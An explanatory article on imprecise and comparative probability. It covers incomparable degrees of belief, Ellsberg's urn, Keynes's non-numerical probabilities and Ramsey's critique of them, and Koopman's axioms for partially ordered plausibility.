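# Partially ordered and lattice-valued degrees of belief

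## What it means for two beliefs to be incomparable

A degree of belief is how strongly a person believes that something is true. On the standard view, which underlies Bayesian statistics and much of economics and philosophy, degrees of belief are probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A person whose beliefs are probabilities therefore considers one of any two things likelier or both equally likely, however unrelated the two things are and however little the person knows about them.

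Some questions about which of two events is more likely seem to have no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a rise of more than four degrees in global temperature by 2080 with at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin. The coin event has probability 3/4. Few people could say whether the climate event is more or less likely than that, and fewer would say that it is exactly as likely. Since John Maynard Keynes in 1921, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have built theories in which a person may leave such a pair unranked. In these theories degrees of belief form a partial order, and in some they form a lattice, which is a partial order with extra structure.

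### Events, probabilities and rankings

Like ordinary probability, all these theories start with a set of states, the ways things might turn out, and exactly one state obtains. An event is a set of states, and it occurs when the state that obtains belongs to it. A proposition such as "the ball is red or black" corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. "Or" then corresponds to the union of two sets, "and" to their intersection, and "not" to the complement.

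A probability function P gives each event a number and obeys three rules:

1. The event that contains every state has probability 1.
2. No event has a probability below 0.
3. If two events have no state in common, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities.

It follows that the empty event has probability 0, that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, and that no event is more probable than an event containing it.

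One can also rank events without numbers, using the relation "X is at least as plausible as Y". X is more plausible than Y if the relation holds only from X to Y, and less plausible if it holds only from Y to X. The two are equally plausible if it holds both ways, and incomparable if it holds neither way. In *Comparative Probabilities* (2019), Konek gives the example of someone who is neither more nor less confident that copper will pass £2 a pound than that nickel will pass £3, and not equally confident of both either.

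A partial order is a ranking that is reflexive (everything ranks at least as high as itself), transitive (if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z) and antisymmetric (no two different things each rank at least as high as the other). Unlike a total order, it may leave some pairs unranked. Different events can tie, as heads and tails do for a fair coin, which would violate antisymmetry if the order applied to events. It therefore applies to degrees of belief, and tied events share one degree.

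Any ranking that mirrors a single probability function is complete, because any two numbers can be compared. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, accordingly included completeness among the axioms for comparative probability; Konek lists it as Totality. Theories of partially ordered belief drop that axiom and keep as many of the others as possible.

### The urn

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

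The known facts fix the probability of red at 1/3 and leave the rest open. Writing p for the probability of black, the distributions compatible with the facts are

P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = p, P(yellow) = 2/3 − p, with p anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

The urn has only 61 possible compositions, from no black balls to 60. The full interval also includes averages of these, and a person who thinks several compositions possible might settle on one of those averages. A person can also hold the whole set of distributions as a single state of belief instead of picking one value of p. Each event then has a lower probability, the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and an upper probability, the largest.

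| Event | Probability | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| no ball (the empty event) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | p | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 2/3 − p | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 + p | 1/3 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 1 − p | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red, black or yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lower probabilities do not add up as probabilities do. Black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0, while "black or yellow" has 2/3. The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability of its complement, so either column can be calculated from the other. Even together, the two columns contain less information than the set of distributions. The rows for black and yellow are identical, and they do not show that each additional black ball means one fewer yellow ball.

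Red is more probable than black when p is below 1/3, and black is more probable when p is above 1/3. A common way to rank events using a set of distributions is to count one event as more plausible than another only if it has the higher probability under every distribution in the set. By this rule, neither red nor black ranks above the other. They don't tie either, because their probabilities are equal only when p is exactly 1/3.

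### Telling a gap from a tie

An observer can mistake incomparability for a tie, since someone who finds red and black equally plausible and someone who cannot rank them will both deny that either is likelier. A test from value theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with what makes things better or worse, separates the two. Boot, who traces the test to the philosopher Joseph Raz, states it for goods. A and B are incomparable if A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved A is still not better than B.

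Suppose X and Y are equally plausible, and X⁺ is slightly more plausible than X. Then, by transitivity, X⁺ is also more plausible than Y. So if X⁺ is more plausible than X but not more plausible than Y, X and Y are not equally plausible.

Adding one red ball to the urn makes 31 red balls out of 91, which raises the probability of red from 30/90 (about 0.333) to 31/91 (about 0.341). The probability of black now ranges from 0 to 60/91 (about 0.659). If the urn had held exactly 30 balls of each colour, red and black would have been equally probable before, and the extra ball would have made red more probable, at 31/91 against 30/91. With the unknown mixture, the extra ball doesn't rank the two, because black is still more probable if there are 45 black balls, and red is if there are ten. Red and black remain unranked until 30 red balls have been added. There are then 60 red balls, as many as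 there could possibly be black ones, so red is at least as probable as black whatever the mixture.

A person need not find red and black incomparable. Someone who treats black and yellow symmetrically, and so gives each a probability of 1/3, will say that red and black were tied and that one more red ball breaks the tie. The test shows which attitude a person has. Whether it is reasonable to leave the two unranked is a separate question, and Schoenfield (2012) argues that it can be in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*. In her example, a detective knows that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 name Smith, and the gun was his, but he has an alibi. Jones left footprints at the scene, and a lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to him, but he has no record and Smith does. The detective has no idea who did it. Then he learns that 69 witnesses named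 Smith, not 68.

Schoenfield holds that the detective may reasonably stay undecided. The detective would have been just as undecided if 69 witnesses had accused Smith from the start, and the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what one concludes from it. Yet if a single probability function represented the detective's beliefs, it would have given Smith and Jones a probability of exactly 1/2 each, and the extra witness would have made Smith the likelier culprit. A set of functions avoids this. Every function in the set can raise Smith's probability slightly while some still put it below 1/2, so the detective takes the new witness into account and still does not think Smith the likelier culprit.

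Not everyone accepts that the test reveals incomparability. One objection is that "more plausible than" is vague, like "taller than average", and that a small improvement only produces another borderline case. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, questions the step from "neither better, nor worse, nor equal" to "incomparable", because there may be a fourth way of comparing, which she calls parity. Boot sides with Raz against her. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) make the broadest challenge in *The Case for Comparability*, arguing that for every comparative expression in ordinary language, any two things it applies to are comparable. If that holds for "confident" as it does for "tall", the detective must be more confident in one suspect's guilt or equally confident in both, and the apparent incomparability is a ranking that is unclear or that the detective cannot identify. The first two objections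 matter less for the urn, because whatever we call the relation between red and black, the set of distributions puts neither above the other, and a single number for each cannot reproduce that.

### Why a pair might go unranked

The urn is a case of too little evidence. Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence, meaning which way it points, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. A coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin that has never been tossed both seem to call for a probability of 1/2, although only the first figure rests on data. Sets of probabilities can represent this difference by giving the first coin the single value 1/2 and the second the whole interval from 0 to 1. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up in how beliefs respond to further evidence, since one more toss hardly moves an opinion based on a hundred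 tosses but moves an opinion based on none a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does record the difference but gives no reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested coin.

Evidence can also be plentiful but conflicting, as the detective's is. Ellsberg allowed that confidence in an estimate may be low despite ample information if the information is unreliable or opinions clash. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails, an observer has more evidence than before but may be no better able to rank the outcomes. The gap between lower and upper probability therefore does not simply measure how much evidence is missing. The source of the gap in such cases is also disputed. Schoenfield holds that the detective's evidence does support some exact degree of belief, and that leaving the matter unranked is permissible only because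 human beings cannot work out what that degree is.

The third reason, which has little to do with evidence, is that nobody has asked the person to compare the two beliefs, or the person has never thought about it. Konek gives the example of a contestant with three doors, a, b and c, one of which hides a car. The contestant thinks a is likelier than b, and b likelier than c, and has expressed no other opinion. Some of the missing comparisons follow from the rules of probability. Since a is likelier than b, "a or c" must be likelier than "b or c". Others stay open, such as whether a is likelier than "b or c". It is if the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but not if they are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and both sets fit what the contestant has said.

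The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing this third case from the other two. A person whose opinions are merely unreported may have an exact probability for everything. With the urn, the person may have no exact probability, in which case no amount of questioning would uncover one. The same set of distributions can describe both situations, so they can't be told apart from the mathematics alone.

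### Ellsberg's bets

Ellsberg asked people to choose a bet from each of two pairs, where every winning bet on the urn paid $100. The first pair was a bet on red and a bet on black. The second was a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". He reported that people very often chose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, and that fewer made the opposite choice in both. No single probability function fits either pattern if people choose the bet they think is more likely to win. A preference for red over black requires P(red) to exceed P(black), and adding P(yellow) to both sides makes "red or yellow", the bet these people rejected, more likely than "black or yellow".

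Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put the questions to colleagues, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational choice the pattern violates, and many kept their answers after thinking them over. Later experiments have often found the same pattern, though some found it less common than its fame suggests. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested the full set of axioms behind expected utility, the theory that people weigh each outcome's value by its probability. They found that people's choices fit the theory as well when probabilities are unknown as when they are known.

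The pattern does not by itself show that beliefs are incomparable, though it is often taken to. The people who showed it had definite preferences in both pairs, and their ranking of the four bets can still be complete even though it breaks the additivity rule. The ranking agrees with the lower probabilities in the table, which are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Ellsberg assumed, for the sake of discussion, that a person can always judge which events are likelier, and attributed the pattern to how far the person trusts that judgement. So the choices count against a single probability function, but they don't show what should replace it or whether it is rational to choose this way.

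### Two lattices

A lattice is a partial order in which any two elements have a least upper bound, their join, and a greatest lower bound, their meet. The smallest lattice with an incomparable pair has four elements:

```
      join of a and b
         /       \
        a         b
         \       /
      meet of a and b
```

Lines lead upwards from lower elements to higher ones. Nothing connects a and b directly, and neither is above the other.

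In any theory of probability, events form a lattice when each set ranks above the sets it contains. Let a be the event "red" and b the event "black". Their join is the union, "red or black", and their meet is the intersection, which is empty because no ball has two colours. Neither event contains the other, so they are incomparable in this order, even if the urn holds exactly 30 balls of each colour. This kind of incomparability concerns how the events overlap, not how strongly anyone believes them.

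In theories of partially ordered belief, the elements of the lattices are degrees of belief. Suppose a person's degree of belief in an event is its pair of lower and upper probabilities, and one pair ranks at least as high as another when both of its numbers are at least as large. Red has the pair (1/3, 1/3) and black has (0, 2/3). Red's first number is larger and its second is smaller, so the two are incomparable. Their join is (1/3, 2/3) and their meet is (0, 1/3), which gives the same four-element shape with different contents. No event in the urn has the join as its degree of belief, not even "red or black", which has (1/3, 1).

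Which beliefs are incomparable also depends on how the degrees are constructed. If each degree is a pair of lower and upper probabilities, black and yellow both have (0, 2/3), so they tie. Adding one black ball to the urn puts black ahead, with (1/91, 61/91) against (0, 60/91) for yellow, as the small-improvement test requires of a tie. If we compare them by the full set of distributions instead, black and yellow are incomparable both before and after the ball is added, because the undisclosed mixture may still contain far more yellow than black.

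## Keynes's probabilities that have no numbers

John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that few probabilities have numerical values and that some pairs of them cannot be ranked. He also described the order that remains among probabilities without numerical values. Fioretti (2001), in *Von Kries and the Other "German Logicians"*, traces the doubt about numerical values to Johannes von Kries, a German physiologist who wrote on probability in 1886, and Keynes acknowledged a debt to him.

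### Probability as a logical relation

Keynes held that probability is a relation between evidence and a conclusion. He wrote a/h for the degree to which evidence h supports conclusion a. It is 1 (certainty) if h proves a, 0 (impossibility) if h disproves a, and otherwise in between. A proposition has no probability by itself, just as no place is distant in itself. New evidence gives the conclusion a new probability relative to the larger body of evidence, but its probability relative to the original evidence stays the same.

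The relation is objective, so it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If a person knows h and sees that h supports a to a certain degree, it is rational for the person to believe a to that degree. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, describes this as extending logic to all arguments, including those whose premises don't guarantee their conclusions. Keynes thought people perceive some of these relations directly, much as they see that a conclusion follows from a premise, and work out the rest by rules.

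Keynes derives numerical probabilities from a rule he named the Principle of Indifference. Two alternatives are equally probable if the relevant evidence about them matches and neither splits into further alternatives of the same kind. The principle makes each ball in Ellsberg's urn equally likely to be drawn, so red has a probability of 1/3. Evidence is seldom so evenly balanced. The more of it there is, the more likely it is to favour one alternative, and then the principle no longer applies.

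### Where the numbers run out

Keynes argued that insurers' prices don't show that every risk has a numerical probability. Lloyd's of London would quote a price for almost anything, but an insurer only needs a premium that exceeds the risk. In August 1912 Lloyd's quoted 60% of the sum insured for a policy that paid out if Woodrow Wilson became US president, 30% for Taft and 20% for Roosevelt. A broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies took in 110 for every 100 he would have to pay out, whichever candidate won, so he could profit without measuring anyone's chances.

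Judges had met the same difficulty. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911) a woman sued because she had no fair opportunity to attend the final round of a newspaper's beauty competition. Twelve of the 50 finalists were to win prizes, which made the average chance about one in four. She had come top of her district, so her chance was better than that of finalists who had not, but nobody could say by how much.

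Many probabilities that lack numbers can still be ordered. For example, three varied experiments make a generalisation more probable than two of them would, and certain marks on a painting make it more probable that a particular artist painted it. Keynes saw no sense in asking how many times more probable the generalisation or the attribution becomes.

Keynes denied that other pairs of probabilities even had an order. He imagined three generalisations, each with its own set of experiments. The first set is the largest, in the second the experimenters varied the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation of wider scope. Keynes thought the question of which generalisation is most probable has no answer, because there is "neither equality nor inequality between them".

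In his best-known example, someone setting out for a walk sees that the barometer is high, which points to dry weather, but that the clouds are black. Keynes argued that on some such occasions rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely as not. He thought the walker may as well decide about the umbrella on a whim and "waste no time on the debate".

Keynes distinguished two meanings of the objection that the probability of rain has a number the walker doesn't know. If the walker lacks evidence, such as a weather chart, then getting the chart would produce a new probability, not reveal the old one. If the walker has the evidence but lacks the skill to reason from it, the idea of an unknown value makes sense, but only up to a point. Keynes held that rational belief depends on the logical relations that human minds can perceive, so a degree of support that nobody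 could ever perceive is no guide to what to believe. He added that nobody had suggested even an impractical method for calculating such a number.

### Paths from impossibility to certainty

To explain the gaps, Keynes redefined "greater" so that one probability is greater than another if it lies between the other and certainty in an ordered series. He compared this with similarity. If the standard is a book bound in red morocco leather, books in blue morocco and in red calf both resemble it more than a book in blue calf does. But blue morocco matches the standard only in leather and red calf only in colour, so there may be no answer to which of them is closer to it.

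Probabilities likewise lie on paths that run from impossibility to certainty, and there is more than one path. Keynes listed four properties:

1. Every probability lies on some path between impossibility and certainty.
2. A path may have gaps, so two degrees on it need not have a third between them.
3. One degree may lie on several paths, so paths can cross.
4. Overlapping stretches join up. If B lies between A and C, and C between B and D, then A, B, C and D form one series.

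To rank two degrees, start from one and move steadily towards certainty. If some such route passes through the other, the other is greater. If no route leads from either to the other, the two are incomparable. Keynes illustrated this with a drawing of nine points. Turned upright, with certainty (I) at the top and impossibility (O) at the bottom, the relations he listed look like this:

```
                I
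          /   /   \   \
    U       A       X       Y
    |        \        \   /
    |          \        W
    |            \    /    \
    |              V          Z
          \       /      /
                O
```

A has a number, and Keynes called the path through it the numerical strand. The other points between O and I, which are U, V, W, X, Y and Z, have none. V is below A, so it has a numerical upper limit. V and Z are both below W, and W is below X and Y, so V and Z are also below X and Y. X and Y are incomparable with each other and with A. V and Z are also incomparable with each other. U is on a path of its own and is incomparable with V, W, X, Y and Z.

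The drawing does not show which real arguments share a path, so Keynes gave two basic rules for deciding this. First, "a and b" is less probable than a, unless a and the evidence together already imply b. Second, a single new fact with no separate relevant parts always makes a conclusion more probable, less probable or exactly as probable as before. Two new facts, one favourable to the conclusion and one unfavourable, may leave the new probability incomparable with the old, as the barometer and the clouds do for the walker.

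Chaining these rules together with equalities from the Principle of Indifference gives further comparisons. Keynes's example was the judgement that Caesar's invasion of Britain is more probable than Romulus's founding of Rome. Tradition supports both, but the tradition about Romulus had to survive longer, and there is other evidence for Caesar's invasion. Keynes doubted that people can compare arguments with no such common form, though he left the point open.

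### Numerical limits

A probability without a number may still lie between two that have numbers. Keynes quoted Darwin, who thought he was no more likely to be right on nearly all points than to toss twenty heads in a row. This comparison limits the probability to at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, without giving it an exact value.

Keynes also showed how to calculate such limits, adapting results of the logician George Boole. Suppose x and y have numerical probabilities x/h and y/h on evidence h, but nobody knows how the two are connected. "x and y" can be no more probable than either x or y. Its probability is x/h minus the probability of "x but not y", which is at most 1 − y/h, the probability of "not y". So the probability of "x and y" lies between x/h + y/h − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of x/h and y/h. If x has probability 0.9 and y has 0.8, the limits are 0.7 and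 0.8. For larger problems Keynes wrote down linear equations, eliminated the terms without numbers, and kept the tightest limits that remained.

### The weight of evidence

The weight of an argument is the amount of relevant evidence behind it, which differs from its probability. A new relevant fact may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Weights are also only partially ordered. Two weights are comparable when one body of evidence for a conclusion contains the other, but often not otherwise. A proposition and its negation always have the same weight, because whatever helps to prove one helps to disprove the other.

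An argument of low weight can still have an exact probability. Keynes described two urns, one with equal numbers of black and white balls and one with an unknown mixture in which each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 for both, but the weight is greater for the first. A scientist's argument for a generalisation may have high weight, because it rests on a great deal of evidence, yet have no numerical probability.

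### Keynes's theory and Ellsberg's urn

Keynes's own rules give a number to the probability of drawing a black ball from Ellsberg's urn, though one might expect him to call it a probability without a number. The evidence about the 60 black or yellow balls is the same for both colours, so the Principle of Indifference applies. Keynes's version of the principle gives equal probabilities to the ways of colouring the individual balls rather than to the possible totals of each colour, because some totals can arise in more ways than others. Among four balls, for example, exactly two can be black in six ways, but exactly one can be black in only four. Each of the 60 balls is then as likely to be black as yellow, and the probability of black is 60/90 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as red.

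Oddly, under this choice, drawing a black ball and keeping it out leaves the colours of the remaining balls as uncertain as before, and the probability that the next ball is black is 59/178, or about 0.33. If the 61 possible totals of black balls had been equally probable, it would be about 0.44, because drawing a black ball would be evidence that the urn holds many more black balls.

Although red and black are equally probable, red presumably has more weight, since the number of red balls is known. Keynes gave no rule that strictly settles this, because he thought weights were often incomparable when the conclusions differ. "Black or yellow" is the negation of red and so has the same weight as red, and "red or yellow" likewise has the same weight as black. In each pair of bets that Ellsberg offered, the two bets are therefore equally probable, and the popular choice is the one with more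 weight. A preference for more weight would explain this pattern. Keynes thought it plausible that people should consider weight when they act, but he found it hard to think of a clear example and was unsure that weight had "much practical significance".

Black no longer has a numerical probability if the evidence stops being symmetrical. Suppose the person who filled the urn, whose honesty is uncertain, reports that most of the 60 balls are black. This raises the probability of black above 1/3, and so above that of red. It stays below 2/3, the probability of "black or yellow", but has no exact value within those limits. Now suppose that an onlooker with poor eyesight reports the opposite. Because the reports conflict, the probability of black may be incomparable with its old value of 1/3, and therefore with the probability of red. It is certain only that it lies between 0 and 2/3, the lower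 and upper probabilities in the earlier table.

### Intervals, a lattice or only an order

Readers of Keynes disagree about what a probability without a number is. According to *Boole, Ramsey and the Keynes-Townshend exchanges on subjective probability*, Keynes's probabilities are generally intervals, which shrink to single numbers only when the weight of the evidence reaches its maximum of 1. The limits that Keynes calculated with Boole's methods support the claim about intervals, but the claim about weight is hard to reconcile with the urn of unknown mixture, where the weight is low and the probability is exactly 1/2.

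Numerical limits also seem to contain less than Keynes wanted, because they can leave out how one probability ranks against another. A generalisation is more probable after three varied experiments than after two. Suppose the only known bounds on either probability are 0 and 1. If each probability were just the interval between its limits, the two would be equal and the ranking would be lost.

Henry Kyburg, a philosopher who developed his own theory of interval-valued probability, took the drawing to show a lattice. The nine points form one if they have no relations beyond those Keynes listed. The join of V and Z is W, the meet of X and Y is also W, and the join of A and X is certainty. But Keynes's four properties don't guarantee a lattice, because they allow a path from Z up to A. With that path, V and Z are both below A and both below W, and since A and W are incomparable, V and Z have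 no least upper bound. Keynes defined sums and products for probabilities, but not joins or meets.

The properties therefore guarantee only a partial order with a bottom, a top and one strand of numbers. Carabelli, who regards the *Treatise* as Keynes's essay on method, finds the same resistance to numbers and rankings in Keynes's later view of economics. In *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, Zappia (2023) considers non-numerical probability the most enduring message of the *Treatise* because of its use in decision theory.

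### Ramsey's objection

The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in his review of the book, *Mr Keynes on Probability* (1922), that Keynes had overrated the difficulty of comparing probabilities. Ramsey held that there is no probability relation between propositions that have no bearing on each other, such as "my carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general", so such pairs are not examples of probabilities without numbers. Where there is a relation, he thought it may have an exact value that people lack the insight to see. He compared Keynes to a surveyor who gives a mountain hidden in mist a non-numerical height because he cannot see whether it is taller or shorter than the others.

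The comparison assumes that the probability has a definite value, as the mountain has a definite height behind the mist. Keynes invited the comparison by calling probability objective, and his appeal to the limits of human reason is a weak answer, because surveyors' abilities are limited too. His point about method is a better answer. We know how to measure the mountain on a clear day, but nobody has described how to measure the walker's probability of rain on the same evidence.

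In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey went further and doubted that the relations exist. He wrote that he did not perceive them and suspected that others didn't either, because they agreed so little about which relation holds between any two propositions. Suppes, in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, points out that this is a psychological argument, and adds that hardly anyone now defends a view like Keynes's. Ramsey's failure to perceive the relations cannot refute someone who claims to perceive them. The disagreement is more damaging, because people who perceived an objective relation ought to agree about it at least in simple cases. Ramsey replaced the relations with degrees of belief, which he measured by the bets a person would accept.

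In 1931, the year after Ramsey died, Keynes responded to him in a review of his collected papers. The blog post *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014) reprints the passage. Keynes now agreed that the calculus of probabilities belongs to formal logic, while the basis of our degrees of belief is "part of our human outfit", like perception and memory, and perhaps a product of natural selection. "So far I yield to Ramsey," he wrote, "I think he is right." But he thought that Ramsey had not yet managed to distinguish rational degrees of belief from belief in general, and that calling induction a useful mental habit did not fully explain it.

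That concession is about where degrees of belief come from. Keynes did not mention numbers or comparability in the passage, so it is no evidence that he had come to think all beliefs comparable. *Boole, Ramsey and the Keynes-Townshend exchanges* cites Keynes's letters to Hugh Townshend in 1937 and 1938 as evidence that he continued to reject Ramsey's theory as a general account. Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, objects that historians have looked at Ramsey's influence too narrowly, only through his criticisms of logical relations and non-numerical probabilities.

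We can keep the order without the logical relations if we apply it to a person's degrees of belief. Ramsey's mountain is then a much weaker objection. If the walker has thought about it and does not rank rain against no rain, there need not be a hidden ranking that the walker has missed. Someone can still insist that there is a hidden ranking, as Schoenfield does for her detective.

Keynes's rules survive as well, as conditions on a reasonable person. For example, someone should not believe "x and y" more strongly than x. But his justification for the gaps no longer works. Keynes could say that a person is right to leave two propositions unranked because the evidence provides no ranking. Without objective relations, a defender of incomparable beliefs needs another justification, and a reply to Ramsey's method, which uses a person's choices between bets to assign every belief a number. The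 defender also has to state which partial rankings are consistent, and the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed a set of axioms for this in 1940.

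## Koopman's axioms for comparing some events and not others

Bernard Koopman, a mathematician at Columbia University, published his theory in "The Axioms and Algebra of Intuitive Probability" and explained it to the American Mathematical Society in a lecture, *The Bases of Probability* (1940). Like Keynes, he thought comparisons were more basic than numbers. He held that comparisons express "the primordial intuition of probability" and that people construct numbers from them only under very special conditions (quoted in Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, 2023).

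Koopman considered the comparisons that one person accepts at one moment and asked which collections of them are consistent, so he did not need Keynes's objective relations between evidence and conclusions. Other people may reject those comparisons, and the same person may reject them in a different mood. Koopman thought this was no more a problem for his theory than for logic, where people can agree on what follows from a statement even if they disagree about whether it is true.

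### The basic comparison

Koopman's theory starts from statements of the form

a/h ≼ b/k

which mean that a, given h, is at most as plausible as b, given k. The letters stand for propositions, and neither h nor k may be impossible. The two sides can tie (≈), one can be less plausible than the other (≺), or they can be incomparable. Keynes also wrote a/h, but for a degree of probability. In Koopman's theory the expression only marks a place in a ranking.

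Koopman explained that ranking single events would not be enough, because people also need to compare how plausible a is if h is true with how plausible it is if h is false. "Given" here means "on the assumption that", not "after learning that", and Eva argues that the connection between such comparisons and learning is more complicated than it looks.

Koopman restricted the theory to propositions that a single decisive experiment could verify, such as "it will rain on this roof tomorrow at this hour". He excluded "Newtonian mechanics is correct" because no single experiment could settle it. The theory therefore doesn't cover Keynes's three generalisations, with their different sets of experiments. Koopman called this a practical limit, not a matter of principle.

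### The axioms

Koopman stated nine axioms, three of which are families of several. Four concern the order itself:

- Verification: if k implies b, then a/h ≼ b/k. Nothing is more plausible than a certainty, so rain tomorrow is at most as plausible as drawing a red, black or yellow ball from the urn.
- Implication: if a/h ≼ b/k and h implies a, then k implies b. Someone who thinks a dart as likely to miss the exact centre of a target as to land somewhere on it must hold that it cannot hit the centre.
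- Reflexivity: if h and k are the same proposition, and "a and h" is the same as "b and k", then a/h ≼ b/k. Given a draw from the urn, "red" and "neither black nor yellow" tie.
- Transitivity: a/h ≼ c/l whenever some third expression ranks at least as high as a/h and at most as high as c/l. If rain is at most as plausible as red, and red as "black or yellow", then rain is at most as plausible as "black or yellow".

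The next three axioms, Antisymmetry, Composition and Decomposition, contain the arithmetic. Koopman's "antisymmetry" is unrelated to the antisymmetry that defines a partial order, so "complement" is a clearer name. Composition and Decomposition both assume that a₁ implies b₁, which implies c₁; that a₂ implies b₂, which implies c₂; and that neither a₁ nor a₂ is impossible.

- Complement: if a/h ≼ b/k, then not-b/k ≼ not-a/h. If rain is at most as plausible as red, then "black or yellow" is at most as plausible as no rain.
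- Composition: if a₁/b₁ ≼ a₂/b₂ and b₁/c₁ ≼ b₂/c₂, then a₁/c₁ ≼ a₂/c₂. Suppose Ann and Ben play in different tournaments. If she is no likelier than he is to reach the final, and no likelier to win it once there, she is no likelier to win her tournament. The same conclusion follows from the crossed comparisons a₁/b₁ ≼ b₂/c₂ and b₁/c₁ ≼ a₂/b₂.
- Decomposition: suppose a₁/c₁ ≼ a₂/c₂. If either of a₁/b₁ and b₁/c₁ ranks at least as high as either of a₂/b₂ and b₂/c₂, then the other member of the first pair ranks at most as high as the other member of the second. If Ann is no likelier than Ben to win her tournament but at least as likely to reach the final, she is no likelier than he is to win the final once there.

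The last two axioms matter only because some pairs may be unranked:

- Alternative Presumption: if a/(h and b) ≼ r/s and a/(h and not-b) ≼ r/s, then a/h ≼ r/s. If a train is no likelier to be late than a fair coin is to land heads, both if it snows and if it doesn't, then it is no likelier to be late than the coin is to land heads.
- Subdivision: split a into n mutually exclusive parts a₁ to aₙ, and b into b₁ to bₙ. If a₁/a ≼ a₂/a ≼ … ≼ aₙ/a and b₁/b ≽ b₂/b ≽ … ≽ bₙ/b, then a₁/a ≼ b₁/b. With two parts, if rain is at most as plausible as no rain, and heads at least as plausible as tails, then rain is at most as plausible as heads.

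No axiom requires every pair to be ranked. Later authors often cite Koopman as a founder of comparative probability but require a complete ranking, as Mackenzie (2025) does in *Subjective inference*. Koopman also asked whether the expressions a/h form a lattice. He suspected that they don't, and he had found no use for the idea.

### Multiplication and addition

Composition and Decomposition govern conditioning. Fine (1973), in *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, describes them as essentially the product rule. Under that rule, the probability of winning a tournament is the probability of reaching the final times the probability of winning the final once there. Composition corresponds to multiplying two probabilities, and Decomposition to dividing one by another.

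No axiom mentions addition. De Finetti made it an axiom that adding the same disjoint event to both sides leaves a comparison unchanged, but Koopman proved a more general rule as a theorem. Suppose X ≼ X′ and Y ≼ Y′, where X and Y cannot both occur and neither can X′ and Y′. Then "X or Y" ≼ "X′ or Y′". Leaving aside events that are certain or impossible, one can derive it as follows:

1. By Complement, not-X is at least as plausible as not-X′.
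2. Y can occur only if X does not, so Y implies not-X, and Y′ likewise implies not-X′. Since Y ≼ Y′, Decomposition shows that Y given not-X is at most as plausible as Y′ given not-X′.
3. By Complement, not-Y given not-X is at least as plausible as not-Y′ given not-X′.
4. By Composition, "neither X nor Y" is at least as plausible as "neither X′ nor Y′".
5. By Complement again, "X or Y" is at most as plausible as "X′ or Y′".

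So the rule for sums follows from the rules for products and complements. The physicist Richard Cox later derived the probability rules in a similar way, though he assumed from the start that degrees of belief are numbers.

If people bet on the events they consider more plausible, the complement axiom alone rules out the popular pattern in Ellsberg's bets. The complement of red is "black or yellow", and the complement of black is "red or yellow", so a person who ranks red above black must also rank "red or yellow" above "black or yellow". The popular bets suggest that people rank red above black but "black or yellow" above "red or yellow". Koopman's theory allows a person to leave both pairs unranked, but then the choices must have some other explanation.

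Conditional comparisons are much more demanding than unconditional ones. In an example from Ibeling and colleagues, "A and B" is exactly as plausible as its negation, and A given B is exactly as plausible as B. Every probability function that matches both judgements gives "A and B" the value 1/2 and B the value 1/√2, which is irrational. Unconditional comparisons never force an irrational value. Ibeling and colleagues also show that conditional comparisons make it harder to check whether any probability function matches a given list. With only unconditional comparisons, the problem is NP-complete, like deciding whether any truth values satisfy a logical formula. Adding conditional ones makes it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which researchers believe is harder. These results are for complete rankings, but the multiplication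 that causes the difficulty is also part of Koopman's theory.

### Why the last two axioms are needed

Koopman noted that Alternative Presumption and Subdivision follow from the other axioms if the ranking is complete. For Subdivision, if a₁/a ≼ b₁/b were false, completeness would make b₁ strictly less plausible than a₁. Every other part of b is at most as plausible as b₁, and every other part of a is at least as plausible as a₁. By the addition rule, b₂ to bₙ together are then at most as plausible as a₂ to aₙ together. By Complement, b₁ is at least as plausible as a₁, which is a contradiction. Without completeness, the first step fails because a₁ and b₁ might be unranked relative to each other.

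Koopman had to assume Alternative Presumption as an axiom because it does not follow from the fact that b is either true or false. One might argue that it does, since a is at most as plausible as r/s in either case. Koopman answered that the same reasoning would prove that no coin can have an even chance of heads, since heads is either true, and so certain, or false, and so impossible. The mistake is to treat accepting "b or not-b" as accepting b or accepting not-b. He assumed the axiom only for finitely many alternatives, because the infinite version leads to paradoxes.

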